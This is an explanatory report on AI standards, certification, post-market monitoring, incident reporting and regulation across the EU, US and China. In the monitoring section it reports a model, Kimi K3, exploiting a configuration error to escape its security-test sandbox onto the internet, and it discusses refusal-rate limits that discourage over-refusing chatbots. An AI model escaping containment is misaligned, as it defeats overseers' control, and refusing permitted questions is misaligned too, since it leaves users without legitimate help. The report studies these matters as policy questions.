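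It rewrites the instruction, tests again with new questions about alarms, and then sends 5% of conversations to the new version for a week. That is 500 conversations, enough to reveal a common fault before it reaches everybody.

The supplier has to tell the company the date of the update, what changed and which tests it repeated. The company tells the staff who take over conversations what to look out for, and records the update for its auditor. It also reports the alarm fault to the supplier, which can then warn its other customers. The company's customers don't need a notice about every update, but if the faulty version had gone live, the company would have had to contact those with alarms who received the wrong advice. A regulator would normally hear about the update only if it led to a serious incident.

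A company that downloads a model's weights avoids surprise updates, so its test results remain valid until it changes something. But nobody else can repair a fault in that copy, and the developer cannot recall the copies that criminals have. AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, which gives defenders roughly that long to prepare. The developer's last chance to prevent harm comes before it publishes the weights, so its assessment has to cover what a skilled user could turn the model into.

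### Monitoring and incident reports

CEN-CENELEC describe post-market monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience with a system to see whether it needs immediate correction. Reading a few conversations is a good start but misses rare faults. If one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong, the broadband company has ten bad ones a week, and a random sample of 100 has only about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them. The company also needs to use complaints, staff reports and automatic flags.

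Some harms become visible only across several conversations. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, after ChatGPT had given him harmful advice in many separate chats over several months. A provider that samples conversations one at a time could easily miss such a pattern, so it has to look at some accounts over time, which creates a privacy risk.

Before connecting an AI agent to real data, organisations should decide who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can switch it off, according to TechInformed's summary of advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

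The formal duty to report an incident depends on whether it is defined as serious. The draft European standard follows the AI Act and defines an incident as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the EU Code of Practice, developers of the most advanced models commit to sending a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

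These definitions leave out most near misses. During security tests in 2026, Kimi K3 used a configuration error to get out of its test environment and onto the internet. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records no direct harm and reports that an outside company, Frontier Security, revealed the incident. Some developers do report more than they must. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report from OpenAI that the AI Act may not have required. But firms with more to hide will report less when reporting is voluntary.

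Companies can also describe their practices through a voluntary framework that the OECD runs at the request of the G7 governments. OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published in November 2026, draws on 31 reports from June to September, compared with 25 in the whole of 2025. The organisations explained how they identify, manage and communicate risks under seven headings, one of which includes incident management. The 2026 version of the framework combines tick boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and compare how they carry it out. But a ticked box for incident management means only that a company says it has a procedure, and readers still need to know how many incidents it handled and which controls failed.

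Much therefore goes unreported. Ziosi and colleagues find that voluntary databases include too few failures by developers, concentrate on prominent cases of misuse and capture gradual harm poorly. Only a small fraction of the recorded incidents led to a visible response. Requiring a full report on every near miss could overwhelm regulators. Aviation partly solves this with a confidential system, run by NASA, through which American pilots and other aviation staff can report near misses. A standard for language models could similarly call for a short form covering the model version, the control that failed and the correction, with full reports only for serious harm.

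### The cost to small firms

Repeating tests takes staff time. If checking each of the broadband company's 500 answers takes two minutes, testing one update takes about 17 hours, and testing six updates a year takes about 100 hours. At £30 an hour, that is £3,000 a year, which is little for a company with half a million conversations a year. The cost would matter more to a two-person firm with a recipe app, which might reasonably test only 50 questions about allergies and rely on users' complaints to find other problems.

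The broadband company could reduce its testing costs by using a program to pick out the answers that changed and checking only those. Suppliers could also help by running common tests once and sharing the results, so that 1,000 customers don't have to repeat them. They could keep old versions available long enough that small firms don't have to test in a hurry. The OECD simplified its 2026 framework partly to make it easier for smaller firms to take part.

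A firm's small size is a poor reason to reduce its safety duties. A small kettle maker has to meet the same safety requirements as a large one because its kettles can scald people just as badly. But the kettle maker can use a tipping test written by a committee, and nobody has yet written a comparable test for a small firm whose assistant talks to children. The fairest help would be shared test questions and limits for common uses such as health advice and tutoring, with the amount of testing based on the possible harm and the number of users.

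## How standards gain force: certification, law and the time they take

Even if a committee wrote a shared set of test questions for assistants that talk to children, the tutoring company could ignore it, because a standard is not binding on its own. Companies follow standards when customers ask for a certificate, when a contract or law cites the standard, or when they fear a lawsuit or want insurance.

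### What a certificate covers

To get a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, a firm hires a certification body. Its auditors read the firm's policies and records, interview staff and check a sample of the work to see whether the firm does what it has written down. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each year between the full ones. The certificate states its scope, meaning the products or activities the auditors examined.

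Several companies behind well-known AI products hold such a certificate. In November 2024 Amazon Web Services announced one for four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models from several developers. Anthropic announced its own in January 2025, issued by the audit firm Schellman, and Microsoft later announced one for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Buyers should check what a certificate covers. Amazon's, for example, covers how Amazon runs Bedrock, but not how Anthropic trained the Claude models available there.

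Anthropic's certificate shows a buyer that outside auditors found a working system of policies, testing, monitoring and assigned responsibilities, but it contains no test results for any model. A certificate from January 2025 would normally still have been valid in October 2026, when METR found Anthropic's risk report far from adequate to rule out misalignment. The two findings are compatible because the auditors checked whether Anthropic has a process for assessing risk, while METR judged whether one assessment from that process was convincing.

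ISO/IEC 42001 is also unusual among international AI standards because firms use it. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (June 2025), and the experts said that few firms adopt the international ones. Industry groups and government institutes publish documents that serve much the same purpose, and many firms feel overwhelmed by the choice. The experts also doubted that anyone could usefully certify a language model, because developers change their models so often that a certificate might soon lose its value. Organisations are easier to certify because they change more slowly.

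### Contracts, courts and insurers

A contract can make any standard binding between two companies. The broadband company could require its supplier to hold a certificate and give four weeks' notice of each update, and could sue if an update arrived without that notice. Roberts and Ziosi describe how this works in industries where a few very large buyers, such as Walmart, demand certificates from all their suppliers. A few large companies sell language models to customers in every industry, so no single buyer has that kind of power. A company with 10,000 conversations a week will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

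Courts can use a standard that a firm never agreed to follow. In a negligence case, a judge must decide what a careful firm would have done, and a published standard is convenient evidence of that. But following common practice does not always protect a firm. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, a tugboat owner was held liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most other owners did not supply them either. An AI company that held every available certificate but skipped an obvious test could face the same argument.

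Legislators can also set a standard's legal effect in advance. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a firm that discovers its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it "substantially complies" with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. It is unclear how a court should judge substantial compliance with a list of voluntary suggestions. The defence also covers AI agents, which were not yet common when NIST published the profile in 2024.

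Insurers have a stronger reason than certification bodies to care about real failures, because they pay for them. So far many have avoided the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI harms from general business liability cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has instead written its own standard for AI agents and linked insurance to certification against it. Such a scheme could reward safer products with lower premiums once insurers have enough claims to tell which products are safer, but they now have very few.

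### From the Commission's request to a presumption of conformity

The European Union gives standards a more precise legal effect, the presumption of conformity. Article 40 of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*) grants it to high-risk systems that follow a cited harmonised standard. An authority that doubts such a system has to show what is wrong with it. A company may use its own method instead, but it must justify that method.

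A European standard passes through six steps. The table shows how far the two most relevant ones have come.

| Step | Who acts | EN 18286, quality management | prEN 18228, risk management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | European Commission | May 2023, amended June 2025 | The same |
| Draft | JTC 21 | October 2025 | December 2025, with a later text in May 2026 |
| Public enquiry | Anyone, through the national standards bodies | From late 2025 | German enquiry closed on 11 November 2026 |
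| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Closed on 11 June 2026 | May not take place |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | Summer 2026 | Not yet |
| Citation in the Official Journal | European Commission | October 2026 | Not yet |

The European Commission also monitors the standards while they are being drafted. In its February 2026 reply to a complaint about secrecy, it said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work as non-voting observers. In February 2025 a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Before citing a standard, the Commission checks, among other things, that the standard's tests are reproducible and that its wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Member states and the European Parliament can still object after the citation, and the Commission can then restrict or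 withdraw it.

EN 18286 exists partly because ISO/IEC 42001 failed such a check. The Commission considered whether the international standard could cover Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management, and concluded that the two differ fundamentally in what they mean by risk and in what the management system is for. The kettle firm's insurance policy shows the difference, since it protected the firm's objectives but didn't reduce the scalds. In the draft of EN 18286, quality means meeting all the requirements that the AI Act places on providers. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists clauses on the supply chain, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. An annex matches the clauses to those of 42001, so a certified firm can reuse much of its paperwork, but its certificate alone isn't enough.

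The standard came out in the summer, according to *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, a blog post by the German consultancy Dr. Datenschutz. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The standard is the first harmonised one for the AI Act, and JTC 21 was still working on all the others that month.

### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

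The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Under these measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version.

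For prEN 18228, this could save months. It also means that a fault a commenter finds in the draft may stay in the first edition. If the Commission cites that edition, companies will get legal protection from a text with a known weakness. The Commission's review is the main safeguard against this.

Even so, the schedule is tight. The Commission cited EN 18286 four months after voting on it ended. If prEN 18228 were approved in December 2026 and took as long, the Commission would cite it in about April 2027.

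The EU has already changed the law to allow for the delay. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The missing standards were one reason, according to *AI Act*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service last updated on 21 October 2026. This table uses the hypothetical products from earlier sections.

| Product | Likely position under the AI Act | Main duties apply from | Presumption of conformity available now |
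|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring assistant, if it assesses pupils or steers their learning | High-risk because of its use | 2 December 2027 | For quality management only |
| Clinic's medication assistant, if it counts as a medical device | High-risk as part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 | For quality management only |
| Broadband company's assistant | Not high-risk; customers must know that they are talking to AI | 2 August 2026 | None |
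| The language model underneath | General-purpose AI model | 2 August 2025 | None |

The tutoring company would check its own conformity, because the AI Act requires an outside body to do this for only a few high-risk uses. Following a cited standard therefore protects the company mainly if an authority investigates it later.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The last row of the table matters most for language models. Article 40 also covers general-purpose models, and it requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", though for these models only "as applicable". According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not requested standards for these models by October 2026.

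Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November 2025, in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, that the Commission wanted to test the Code of Practice before pursuing such standards, a delay that could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. That date still looks realistic. The first request for AI standards led to a citation after about 41 months. At the same pace, a request in January 2027 would lead to a citation in June 2030.

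Until then, developers that sign the Code can rely on it to show that they meet the Act's obligations. Those that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show this in some other way. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the Parliament's researchers point out that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. A signatory could therefore follow the Code and still have to argue with the AI Office about whether it has done enough.

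The Code's main advantage is speed. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. No national standards body voted on it, and the experts could cover subjects, such as a model's dangerous capabilities, that a formal committee might have needed years to agree on.

Its force depends on enforcement. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three organisations, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell. The organisations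 want the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of a model from the market. They warn that the most demanding obligations rely on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. This request seems right whatever happens to the Code, since a harmonised standard would have the same weakness if nobody could verify developers' claims about their models.

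### The United States and China

No federal law in the United States makes NIST's guidance binding on AI developers in general. California comes closer with SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law doesn't name a standard, so a developer could meet this requirement by describing a fairly loose approach. But developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's framework says it follows a NIST document, California can enforce that otherwise voluntary commitment, which gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible.

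Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, with power to block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the present Congress and have to be reintroduced. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report, Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress.

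China ties its standards more closely to permission to operate. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company has to pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion. GB/T 45654, the national standard with the clause on "mainstream perception", sets out what such a service should do. The prefix "GB/T" means that the standard is recommended, but a company that wants to register has good reason to treat it as mandatory. China's 2025 standard on labelling AI-generated content has the prefix "GB", which means that it is mandatory.

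The Chinese documents also set numerical pass marks, which international drafters avoid. TC260-003, the 2024 technical document that preceded GB/T 45654, calls for human review of at least 1,000 answers, of which at least 90% must be acceptable. A chatbot should refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of those on a permitted list. Assessors can easily check these figures, and the 5% limit sensibly discourages developers from building chatbots that refuse everything. But a fixed pass mark is unsuitable for some uses. The clinic's assistant, for example, would have passed under a 10% limit even though it gave unsafe advice on about 9% of questions.

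Roberts and Ziosi explain that a World Trade Organization agreement encourages countries to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist, but allows exceptions where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The exceptions are broad enough that China and the EU can both adapt or reject ISO's texts, so an ISO standard on language models would not by itself make rules uniform worldwide.

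### Who should write the standards, and when

Roberts and Ziosi think that bodies such as ISO and IEC should leave the newest technical questions to others. These bodies take 18 to 36 months to produce a standard, and one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs about a year and a half to become comfortable with the procedures. Roberts and Ziosi would have them write higher-level standards on well-established problems and work with faster organisations, such as MLCommons and the government AI safety institutes, which would supply the detailed tests.

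Roberts and Ziosi consider two alternatives. The first is for newer organisations to replace the old ones, as happened with the internet, where ISO's standards lost to those of the Internet Engineering Task Force. But companies needed common internet standards for their products to work together, whereas complying with a safety standard mostly means spending money to protect other people, so somebody has to press companies to do it. Governments already rely on the formal bodies, and certification schemes already exist around them. The second alternative is for ISO to use its fast-track procedures more. Roberts and Ziosi reply that these are still too slow for AI and involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to get their own text approved.

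The strongest reason for waiting is that a standard can keep a bad test in use. Suppose a harmonised standard had accepted any automated grader that agreed with human experts on 90% of answers. The clinic's grader would have qualified, although it missed four in ten unsafe answers. Researchers might point out the fault within weeks, but companies would keep their presumption of conformity until a committee revised the text or the Commission withdrew the citation. Fairness is even harder to standardise. One interviewee mentioned an American rule of thumb that compares how often employers select people from different groups, and said a standard based on it would be illegal to use in Britain.

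Waiting also has drawbacks. The EU postponed the duties for systems like the tutoring assistant by 16 months, and pupils will go without that protection in the meantime. Dividing the work between slow and fast bodies is a reasonable way to reduce both problems, but it creates another. If a formal standard refers to a particular version of an outside test, the test will go out of date. If it refers to whatever version is current, a consortium that includes large AI companies could change what the law in effect requires without any public body's agreement. A body with a public mandate would have to approve each new version quickly. The safety institutes would be natural candidates for the technical work, but Roberts and Ziosi found that they had only weak links to the ISO/IEC committee.

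### Industry influence and closed meetings

Large companies also have advantages in the formal standards bodies. An interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that some experts, well paid by big technology companies, spend 80 hours a week on standards, while people from civil society struggle to find five. Other interviewees said that multinational companies gain influence by placing experts on several national committees, because each country has one vote. Yet OpenAI and some other developers of advanced models were largely absent, so the committees could have too little knowledge of the newest models as well as too few independent voices.

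Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, has complained that outsiders cannot see the minutes or the list of participants. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cited transparency as a key principle of standardisation. In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and release the minutes and working documents.

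The group's legal argument is that if harmonised standards are law, the public should be able to see who wrote them. It relies on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, in *James Elliott Construction*, the court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law. In March 2024, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards despite their copyright (Euronews, 2024).

In its reply, the Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect before citation, and that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. It also said that it does not hold the minutes or know the experts' employers. This is less persuasive because, by its own account, several of its officials can log in to the platform where JTC 21 keeps its documents. The Commission has a better case for not applying the conflict-of-interest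 rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, since they would keep out anyone who works for an AI provider. The committee needs such people, but publishing the names of experts' employers would not exclude anyone.

In an answer attached to the Commission's, the standards bodies say that their rules restrict working documents to participating organisations and that the public can comment during the enquiry. They add that they have done more for AI than is usual, with a website and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. But getting a draft to comment on can be expensive. The German standards body charges at least €173.40 for CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management, although some national bodies let people read drafts free online during an enquiry.

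On industry's influence, the Commission cites a JTC 21 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That share doesn't show how many hours each expert contributed, and an "independent" may be a consultant with undisclosed clients. The leadership of the work is better evidence of influence from outside industry. An organisation for small businesses chairs the group responsible for both EN 18286 and prEN 18228. The EU also pays consumer, environmental and trade union organisations to take part in standardisation.

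The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. Her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), notes that the court has never decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more open, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the result on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

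Her suggestions are not binding, but the Commission could act on them through its requests for standards. Its request to CEN and CENELEC already requires them to report every six months on how they involve small firms and civil society. The Commission has yet to write the request for standards on general-purpose models, and could use it to ask for published agendas and a list of the experts' employers before drafting begins.
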